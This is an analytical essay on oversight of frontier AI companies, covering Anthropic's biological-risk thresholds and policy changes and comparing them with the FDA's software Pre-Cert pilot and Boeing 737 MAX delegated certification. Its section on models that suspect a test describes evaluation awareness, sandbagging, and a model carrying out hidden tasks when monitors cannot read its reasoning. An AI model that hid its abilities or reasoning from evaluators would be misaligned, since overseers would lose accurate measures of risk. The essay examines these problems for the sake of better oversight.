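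Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. With eight-hour days, that is 120 hours of work done in 16 hours, or 7.5 times as fast. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated small variations on existing work. It made teams much faster but did not give them a leading specialist's judgement, which is what the threshold concerns.

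Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. He expects some future model to make a sudden jump and doubts that these exercises will catch it in advance.

The complaint is fair, and Anthropic does give a number for another threshold, the one for models that could automate AI research. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85% on an internal test built from real engineering problems. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. A similar figure for feasibility in biology would be rough, but outsiders could at least see how close each model had come, and Anthropic would find it harder to reinterpret a high score afterwards.

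### What crossing the higher threshold would change

Under Anthropic's plan, crossing the CB-2 threshold would change less than the description of the danger suggests. The company promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and share advice on detecting them with policymakers. But it had already applied the extended protections to Opus 5.5, which now restricts some biology research that could be used for good or harm, though not to the weaker Sonnet 5.5. In practice, this creates a middle tier that is not in the policy.

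The policy also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including security roughly equivalent to level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level should stop most attacks by the world's best hacking organisations. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach it alone when a model crosses the CB-2 threshold.

A model's protections can also change while its classification stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and the model still refused work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change was an improvement if most of the blocked requests were harmless, but outsiders can't tell from the classification whether they were.

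Anthropic classifies its models by capability, then its customers by who they are. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations, such as life science laboratories and computer security teams, can use Mythos.

### A company that marks its own test

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of its safety policy) make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

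Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The trust can request a review in other cases, but a finding about biological weapons doesn't trigger one by itself. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

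The company that makes these decisions has a commercial interest in them, because stronger filters annoy customers and a delay gives rivals time to catch up. It could avoid both by testing a model badly. A model often does better if it can reason step by step or make several attempts, so a test that leaves out these techniques underestimates it. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted such techniques. Anthropic (2026) says the risk of a large underestimate was low. There is no sign that the omission was deliberate, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but the example shows that a weak test could easily go unnoticed.

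A company can also change the threshold. These are some of the main changes since 2024:

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and moved full assessments from every three months to every six | Fixed tests go out of date, and frequent testing left too little time to improve the methods |
| April 2025 | OpenAI dropped its rule against releasing models above "medium" risk | Safeguards can make a high-risk model safe enough to release |
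| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard had to stop | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger came from large numbers of users |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with company plans and recommendations for the industry | One company pausing alone could leave the least careful companies in front |
| May 2026 | Anthropic reworded CB-2 | The new wording better describes the threat |
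| July 2026 | Anthropic clarified that AI must speed up overall progress, not just offset a slowdown, to cross the research threshold | The threshold should identify the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Not every change loosened the rules. Anthropic added thresholds in March 2025, for example, and in April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

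The May 2026 change is the hardest to assess. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the old wording covered help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic presented this as a clarification.

The new wording took effect about two weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it did not cross CB-2. The same evidence would have supported a crossing more strongly under the old wording. Outsiders can't rule out that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model, though this isn't proven, since a shortage of top experts may really be what prevents such attacks. They could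 rule it out if Anthropic had to keep a threshold fixed for any model it had already begun to test.

The July change matters for a similar reason. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times, and objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the research threshold. Under the July wording, even a threefold speedup would not be enough by itself to cross the threshold, because if progress would otherwise have slowed to a third of its usual pace, AI would only have kept it steady.

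### Promises that depend on rivals

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, its promises to delay have been conditional on its rivals and have applied only to models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads its rivals, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will wait until its own argument is as strong. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

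Fortune (2025) reported that a related clause in OpenAI's framework would let the company consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that if it relaxed its requirements, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the time, argues that the framework was a weak commitment in any case because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

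The argument for these clauses has some merit, because withholding a dangerous model may prevent little harm if a similar one is already available to everyone. Google DeepMind made a related point in February 2025, arguing that one company's security measures are worth much less if others don't adopt them.

Each company decides for itself whether its rivals are careless enough to justify loosening its own safeguards, and it has a commercial reason to decide that they are. If several companies have clauses that allow this, one reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards. Two models with identical test results can also get different safeguards because of what a third company did, which a framework based purely on capability would not allow.

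### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by giving it a chance to break rules.

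A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily act on it. The finding also concerns tests of behaviour, while the biological thresholds depend on tests of skill. But a model could deliberately fail a skill test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Sandbagging would affect conclusions based on a model's failures much more than those based on its successes. A model that solves a hard biology problem has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may not have shown it. Anthropic's CB-2 decisions depend on failures, such as the lack of new ideas, so hidden ability would lead Anthropic to underestimate the model, which is the mistake that matters most. Mythos 5.2's weaknesses resemble those of earlier models, which makes inability the likelier explanation.

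Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, notes that its assessment of misbehaviour is limited partly because AI may know it is being tested without Anthropic detecting this.

The company's main defence is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When monitors could read this reasoning, they almost always caught Opus 5.5 carrying out a hidden task. When they couldn't, the model succeeded 49% of the time on one test. The defence would therefore weaken if models stopped writing down what they were really doing.

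Training compute doesn't have this problem, because a model can't change how many operations its training took. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold as a backstop, so a large model gets some outside attention even if it does poorly on every dangerous task.

### Grading the company instead

If a company can write its own test and a model may be able to cheat on it, outsiders might learn more by assessing the company itself, as several groups already try to do.

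The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is much more capable than people.

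SaferAI, a French nonprofit, looks more narrowly at how companies identify, analyse and control risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It also lowered Anthropic's rating after the company revised its policy in October 2024, because the new version was less specific. Outside raters can therefore penalise a company for weakening its framework, even if the company calls the change an improvement.

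The two groups agree on the top two companies but rank the next two differently. The index put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. If the law imposed stricter duties on companies with low grades, the choice of grader could determine which companies faced those duties. Both groups depend heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them. Both sets of scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so they don't cover the current version.

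Auditors with access to the companies could find out more. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes such audits. The paper comes from AVERI, an institute that Brundage founded to promote outside checks on AI developers. It describes four "assurance levels", which measure how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

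No legal duty depends on the index, SaferAI's ratings or an AVERI assurance level. A company graded D has the same obligations as one graded C+, unless customers or investors demand more. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge very large developers more formally, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

Officials have had to improvise. After Anthropic launched Fable 5, people worried about its safeguards raised their concerns through informal talks, according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* by the biosecurity group SecureBio. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. SecureBio fears that officials would react the same way to a model with dangerous biological abilities, a danger they understand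 far less well.

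## The US trial of certifying medical software companies

Private groups grade AI companies mostly from what the companies publish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had much better access when it tried something similar with medical software companies between 2017 and 2022. In its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program, officials spent days with volunteer companies to find out whether appraising a company could replace part of the review of its products. This is probably the closest any regulator has come to trying a maturity test for software. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), explains why the agency ended the pilot without certifying any companies.

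### Why software strained the ordinary rules

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need to be reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices, such as bandages, only have to meet general rules. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, must also meet "special controls" for their type, for example a performance test. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need the FDA's approval before sale.

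The maker of a class II device usually files a 510(k), an application showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device has no equivalent, so it starts in class III even if it is fairly harmless. Its maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II.

These rules work less well when a product keeps changing. A maker needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or gives the device a new purpose. In the Working Model of its *Software Precertification Program* (2019), the fullest description of the program's design, FDA observed that hardware makers change their products every few months to years, and software developers every few weeks to months. A company that updates its software monthly has to decide 12 times a year whether to file, and may wait months for an answer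 when it does. Some updates fix bugs or security holes, so the delay can endanger patients.

The FDA was also concerned about the number of applications. In slides from January 2019, it said it handled about 3,500 510(k) applications and 2,200 requests for early advice a year, and warned that digital health could increase this workload exponentially (FDA, 2019).

### Appraising the company

Pre-Cert covered software that has a medical purpose of its own, such as a program that looks for disease in scans, but not software built into a hardware device. Under the Working Model, a company would first choose which part of its organization to have appraised. The FDA allowed this because culture can vary a lot between the units of a large company. Appraising a smaller part of a company is more accurate, but it also lets the company present its most careful division.

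FDA staff, or later an accredited outside appraiser, would then look for excellence in five areas:

- product quality, meaning how well the company develops, tests and maintains its software;
- patient safety, as a critical factor in every decision;
- clinical responsibility, which includes evaluating products properly and considering how people will use them;
- cybersecurity responsibility;
- proactive culture, meaning that the company watches for problems and learns from them.

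An appraisal would take two to five days. Appraisers would interview the people who did the work, follow selected products through development, and ask for measurements showing that the company's procedures had the intended effect.

Each company could choose its own measurements. In one of the FDA's examples, a company counts old bugs that return after an update, which is good evidence of how well it controls changes. In another, a company tracks how quickly it gets changes to market and whether users like its new features. The second company's measurements aren't specific to medical software, and a medical app that users like can still give wrong advice.

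Companies that passed Pre-Cert would receive one of two levels of certification. Level 1 was for companies that did well in all five areas but had a limited track record, including some that had never sold a medical device. Level 2 also required a proven record of developing, delivering and maintaining products.

### Lighter review and monitoring after sale

The benefit of a certificate would have depended on the product. The FDA planned to use an international scale that sorts medical software into four types, based on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software diagnoses or treats it, drives decisions about care, or only informs them.

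| Type of software | First version | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV: diagnoses or treats a critical condition | Streamlined review | Streamlined review | No review |
| III: for example, drives care for a critical condition | Streamlined review | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | No review |
| II: for example, drives care for a serious condition | Level 1: streamlined review. Level 2: no review | No review | No review |
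| I: for example, informs care for a serious condition | No review | No review | No review |

Suppose a level 2 company sells software that flags scans with possible signs of a stroke, so that a doctor looks at those scans first. A stroke is a critical condition, and sorting patients by urgency counts as driving care, so the software is type III. The FDA would review the first version but not later changes, even major ones. A level 1 company with the same product would need a review for each major change. Where the table lists "no review", the company itself would decide whether the product was ready, much as aircraft manufacturers approve parts of their own designs under authority delegated by their regulator.

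Streamlined review would leave out documents that mainly show a company's software development practices, since appraisers would already have examined those practices. The company would still submit evidence about the product itself, including its clinical performance, hazards, security threats and instructions. Reviewers might watch a demonstration by screen sharing or look through test logs.

After release, the company would send the FDA regular summaries of the product's effects on health, its users' experience and its technical performance. In one of the agency's examples, a company notices that radiologists increasingly disagree with its software when it detects disease. The company traces the problem to a defect and fixes it, and the correction counts in favour of keeping its certificate. That would give companies a reason to look for problems and report them. But the FDA planned to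 look at trends and summaries, not raw data, so a company could have left out awkward results. It would still have had to report injuries under existing rules.

Recurring safety problems, a merger, a major reorganisation or a move into a new field of medicine could trigger another appraisal. Google bought Fitbit, one of the companies in the pilot, before the pilot had finished. A certificate based on a company's culture can go out of date after a single takeover, although supporters of regulating AI developers argue that companies change more slowly than models.

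### Two ways of testing the idea

The FDA began with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung, Roche, Johnson & Johnson, and Tidepool, a small nonprofit that makes software for people with diabetes. The agency later invited other companies to volunteer products as test cases.

The Test Plan for FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) was meant to determine whether a company appraisal and a streamlined review together gave as good a basis for a decision as the normal process. In the first test, staff took applications the FDA had already decided and kept only the parts a streamlined review would include. They added a summary of a company appraisal, and experienced reviewers judged whether they could have reached a decision from this smaller file.

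The summary was a mock-up that staff wrote from public comments and their visits to pilot companies. The test could therefore show whether reviewers thought they had enough information, but not whether a real appraisal had judged a company correctly.

In the second test, the FDA appraised companies that were about to apply for permission to sell a product. Each company filed the usual full application, and staff built a smaller mock file from it. A separate team tried to reach a decision from the smaller file and could request specific missing sections. The FDA always based its official decision on the full application, so the experiment did not lower the standard for any product on sale.

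The design was sensible because it produced two reviews of the same product and showed which missing documents mattered. But it didn't compare either review with what later happened to patients. The FDA planned to consider the model confirmed once it stayed unchanged over several applications, which would show that the process was stable, but not that it was safe. Companies that volunteer for days of scrutiny are also unlikely to be careless, so the pilot couldn't show whether appraisers would recognise a bad company.

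### From a promising update to a cautious report

In mid-2019 the FDA (2019) reported good progress. Reviewers in the first test generally thought they could reach a decision from the smaller file. Appraisals took three or four days instead of the expected five, and the agency thought they gave a comprehensive view of a company's abilities. The second test was still under way.

The results soon became less clear. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that reviewers needed varying amounts of the missing information to reach a result comparable to a normal review. Documents connecting a product's clinical evidence with its intended use and performance were essential. Companies had many measurements of user experience and technical performance, but the FDA found it harder to identify measurements of whether products improved health.

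By September 2022 the FDA was more cautious even about the first test. It now thought that an appraisal summary should be either a short statement that the company was certified, which reviewers would accept without looking further, or a detailed report that they would study alongside the product. Anything in between left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

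The device regulation expert Lenz (2022) pointed out in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that a detailed report might be as much work as the documents it replaced. A short statement saves work only if reviewers trust a judgement whose basis they can't see. An AI regulator that relied on outside assessors would also have to choose between a detailed report and a short statement.

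### More than 250 indicators

The FDA had not set its appraisal criteria in advance because it didn't want to restrict the design too early. As a result, the appraisals were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The agency concluded that it would have to define beforehand what appraisers should look for and train dedicated teams to judge companies consistently.

Choosing what to measure was also difficult. The FDA collected more than 250 indicators from companies, public comments and published research, and sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, patients' use of the product, regression testing (checking that an update hasn't broken something that worked), releases, rollbacks to an earlier version, services and security. Many overlapped, because companies used different names and formulas for similar things. The FDA struggled to combine their data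 in a way that it could repeat from one company to the next.

Even a standard formula can mislead. One indicator that companies used was defect density:

defect density = confirmed defects ÷ thousands of lines of code

A program with 20 confirmed defects in 10,000 lines scores 2 defects per 1,000 lines. If another company needs 20,000 lines to do the same job and also has 20 defects, it scores 1, although its product is no safer. A company that tests less will also confirm fewer defects, so a regulator that rewarded low scores would give companies a reason not to look for them.

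The appraisals gave the FDA a better idea of what to look for. It learned more from evidence that procedures worked than from the written procedures alone. At the most basic level, a company could show that it followed its procedures. A more mature company could show that it used its measurements to keep products safe, and the most mature could name occasions when a measurement had led it to improve a product. An AI company could meet a similar standard by naming a release that it had changed or delayed because of a safety test, which would be harder to fake than a policy document.

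### Reviews that an appraisal couldn't replace

The most important finding was that appraising a company could replace only part of the review of its products. Information about how a company develops software was useful for several of its products, so the FDA thought appraisals could reduce the number of individual reviews and simplify the rest. But appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. The agency also could not yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

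The finding does not settle whether some moderate-risk products could skip these reviews. Lenz reads it more strongly, as apparently confirming that class II devices need a review before sale even when the company has passed an appraisal. Either way, the result fell well short of the Working Model, which would have let level 2 companies release types I and II without any review.

A careful company can still make a product that doesn't work. For example, software trained mostly on scans from one brand of machine may do badly on scans from another. A reviewer would discover this from the product's clinical results, not from the company's bug-tracking system.

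The finding is good evidence against replacing product tests with a maturity test, but not against using both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed verifier's judgement of a very large developer would supplement the reports on its models. Pre-Cert's results would be a reason for concern only if lawmakers later exempted well-run AI companies from testing their models.

### Legal obstacles

Some of the pilot's problems came from legal limits on the FDA rather than from the quality of the appraisals. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions, and the FDA limited the pilot to nine companies. The agency also had no power to demand information that existing law didn't already require, so the companies provided anything extra voluntarily.

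The FDA could formally apply the new approach only to De Novo requests, and the pilot's nine companies produced few suitable devices. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also sets special controls for that type of device, and any company that later sells an equivalent product must meet them. If those controls came from Pre-Cert, they would have applied to companies that had never joined the pilot.

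Congress could remove these obstacles. The FDA could also compare companies more easily if more of them took part and it had the power to demand data in a standard form, though somebody would still have to choose the measurements. New powers would not solve the main problem, because an appraisal of a company can't include clinical results for a product the company hasn't built yet.

### Objections from senators and small companies

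Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, first raised concerns about Pre-Cert in a letter in October 2018. The FDA replied in June 2019 that the programme was critical for smart oversight of new digital technologies. In a second letter, more than a year after the first, the senators questioned whether appraisals could ensure public safety, whether the De Novo route was appropriate, and whether data collected after sale would be effective, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA's final report later supported much of their concern about appraisals and the De Novo route.

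Some software developers also doubted that the pilot was legal. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, which represents them, argued that the FDA had no authority to take medical software out of the normal 510(k) process, according to MedTech Dive.

Other critics thought Pre-Cert would favour large companies. The law firm Mintz reported in *Software Update* (2019) that small companies worried an appraisal would take at least as much time and work as the normal route. The consultant Scott Thiel thought the documentation could be especially hard for companies new to medical devices, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019).

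Much of the cost of an appraisal is the same however many products a company sells. If a hypothetical appraisal costs $200,000 and saves $50,000 per product, a company with ten products gains $300,000, while a startup with one product loses $150,000.

The FDA tried to address such concerns in the program's design. Companies of any size could apply, level 1 was open to newcomers, existing quality certificates could count as evidence, and small companies could show excellence in their own way. These measures would have removed formal barriers, but a company with one product would still have had less to gain. Mintz noted that the FDA could have eased the concern by publishing how many companies had joined after the first nine and how large they were, but its 2019 update included neither.

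### Approving changes in advance

Congress acted on the problem of frequent updates, but not by certifying companies. In December 2022, three months after the final report, it passed a law that lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

In guidance it finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for plans for AI devices to include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it every three months and promise to release an update only if the software still found at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raised no more false alarms than before. The maker would need a new application if it wanted the software to look for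 brain tumours as well, because that is a new purpose.

Pre-Cert had included a similar idea in its Regulatory Framework, another part of FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), where special controls could have let companies make certain changes without review. The 2022 law lets FDA approve such changes in advance without appraising the company. Because each change plan is approved for a particular product, a company with a poor culture can still get a good plan approved. Even an excellent company needs the normal review for its next product.

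Change plans suit software with a single job, because its maker can list the likely changes and set a pass mark for each. They would be harder to use for a general-purpose AI model, since retraining can give it abilities nobody planned. A developer could still agree in advance on which updates were routine and which results would require a new safety report. That would partly answer Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that laws about models can't easily define what counts as a new model.

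As of 2026, Congress does not appear to have given the FDA the broader powers it wanted. According to the agency's page on the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, a new approach to regulating this software would still require a change in the law.

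## Boeing and delegated aircraft certification

The FDA never certified a software company, so its pilot couldn't show what a trusted company would do with more freedom. Aviation has decades of experience with giving companies that kind of freedom. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets qualified manufacturers check parts of their own aircraft, and Boeing had this authority while it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

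### Certificates for the design, the factory and each aircraft

The type certificate for a new design usually takes five to eight years to obtain. To get a production certificate, the manufacturer needs a quality system that can reproduce the design accurately, so the FAA assesses the company as well as the product. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

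The FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own staff who act for the FAA. When Boeing's engineers submit evidence that a part meets a regulation, other Boeing employees can decide on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence is good enough. Boeing pays these delegates, but they are supposed to judge as independently as a government official would.

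Congress has allowed the FAA to delegate certification work since 1958. After the 737 MAX crashes, the transportation secretary appointed five aviation experts to review the process. Their *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) counts about 7,500 private delegates, compared with 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. Delegates can't grant exemptions or approve unproven technology. Within those limits, the FAA delegates more to companies when it has more confidence in their risk management. It audits each company's delegated unit in detail every two years.

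Confidence in the company therefore affects who reviews a design, but someone still reviews it. This approach is more cautious than the FDA's plan for medical software, but it works only if the delegates are independent and the FAA learns what they know.

### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA therefore had to examine only the parts that changed and the parts those changes affected. The FAA initially kept 58 of the project's 93 certification plans and delegated the other 35 to Boeing, then delegated more as the project went on.

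The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Before each crash, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the first flight, until the pilots lost control.

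The Changed Product Rule made this combination easy to miss. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, points out that the sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and that MCAS did not affect them. But the sensors did affect MCAS, and the rule didn't cover old parts that could make a new one fail.

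### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Engineers assess a new function by listing the ways it could fail and grading the consequences. The worst grade, "catastrophic", requires much stronger proof that the failure won't happen. The grade can depend on how quickly they expect pilots to react.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's delegates knew about the test. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules didn't require Boeing to report the result.

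In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, which older 737s already had. They worried that emphasising a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan. Boeing also never classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted more attention from the FAA.

Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let it act more strongly at low speed, so the aircraft would meet the rules on behaviour near a stall. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from about 0.6. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the redesign.

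Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The officials who approved the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, investigated this in 2020. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in test flights did know about the redesign, but certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents about the change. The information did not reach the people who needed it because Boeing did not disclose it and FAA staff communicated poorly with each other.

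### What failed

The Special Committee and a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General both concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee argued that the process must be flawed if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice. The reviews disagree more about which part of the process was to blame.

Trust in past performance probably made MCAS look safer than it was. According to the Special Committee, MCAS extended a flight control system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. Those hours were weak evidence about MCAS, because it did something new. The FAA at first kept control of the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated them to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

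The Special Committee is less critical. It stresses that the FAA delegated the flight control system only after several years of review, and that both Boeing and the FAA tested MCAS in flight. But a long review is less reassuring when the documents under review don't describe what the software can do.

Classifying the changes as small also did harm. The FAA's guidance on when an aircraft needs a new type certificate dealt mainly with large structural changes and contained little about software. The Special Committee asked a wide range of experts whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have made it safer, and all of them said no. They may be right, since the FAA already had to examine MCAS as a changed part, but a new certificate would also have covered the old sensors.

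How Boeing described MCAS probably mattered more than the kind of certificate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing should have treated MCAS as novel and clearly pointed it out to the FAA's technical staff. The FRONTIER Act's rule on "substantially modified" models could give AI developers a reason to understate a change in the same way.

There is more evidence that the FAA supervised the delegates poorly. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. That office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them had little experience. A delegate with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

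These arrangements kept some of the most important warnings inside the company. In 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it did in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the delegate did not pass them on to the FAA.

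Delegates also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General later concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its staff enough independence.

More government engineers would not have solved all of these problems. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company, including on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In a survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents thought nobody would address safety concerns, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

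### The case for delegation

Some delegation is probably unavoidable. The Special Committee argues that government engineers lose touch with new technology once they leave industry, and that an FAA that did everything itself would delay new designs, including safer ones. Canadian and European regulators delegate too. As the FAA gradually expanded delegation, the fatality rate on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019.

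This shows that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but not that it made flying safer, because technology and training also improved. The figures leave out the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, although both happened in the 2019 fiscal year. With about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 deaths per 100 million means only about six deaths. The two aircraft belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, so their passengers don't appear in American statistics. The safety of a country's airlines is therefore a poor measure of how well it certifies the aircraft it exports.

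The reviews also had different evidence. The Special Committee worked collaboratively with Boeing and the FAA and did not investigate the accidents. One member said that examining emails was outside its remit, KVIA reported. The House staff had about 600,000 pages of records, including internal messages, but they worked for one party. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two senior Republicans on the House committee took a narrower view. They thought the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now needed to reconsider.

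Checking such assumptions is a large part of a regulator's job, so the Republicans' explanation still points to weak oversight. The FAA couldn't have reviewed everything on the MAX, but it could have reviewed the software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded that extensive delegation isn't inherently unsafe if the regulator stays involved.

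### The 2020 certification law

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. The agency had promised not to delegate any of the necessary review to Boeing. Even so, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate decisions about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve the delegates in a manufacturer's unit, and managers may not interfere with their work.

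These rules directly address what went wrong on the MAX without ending delegation. Putting such changes into practice took longer. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA still did not focus its oversight of Boeing's unit on the greatest risks. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but the office still lists two as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

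### The door plug and the production cap

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Because the failure was in production rather than design, better rules on design approval would not have prevented the accident.

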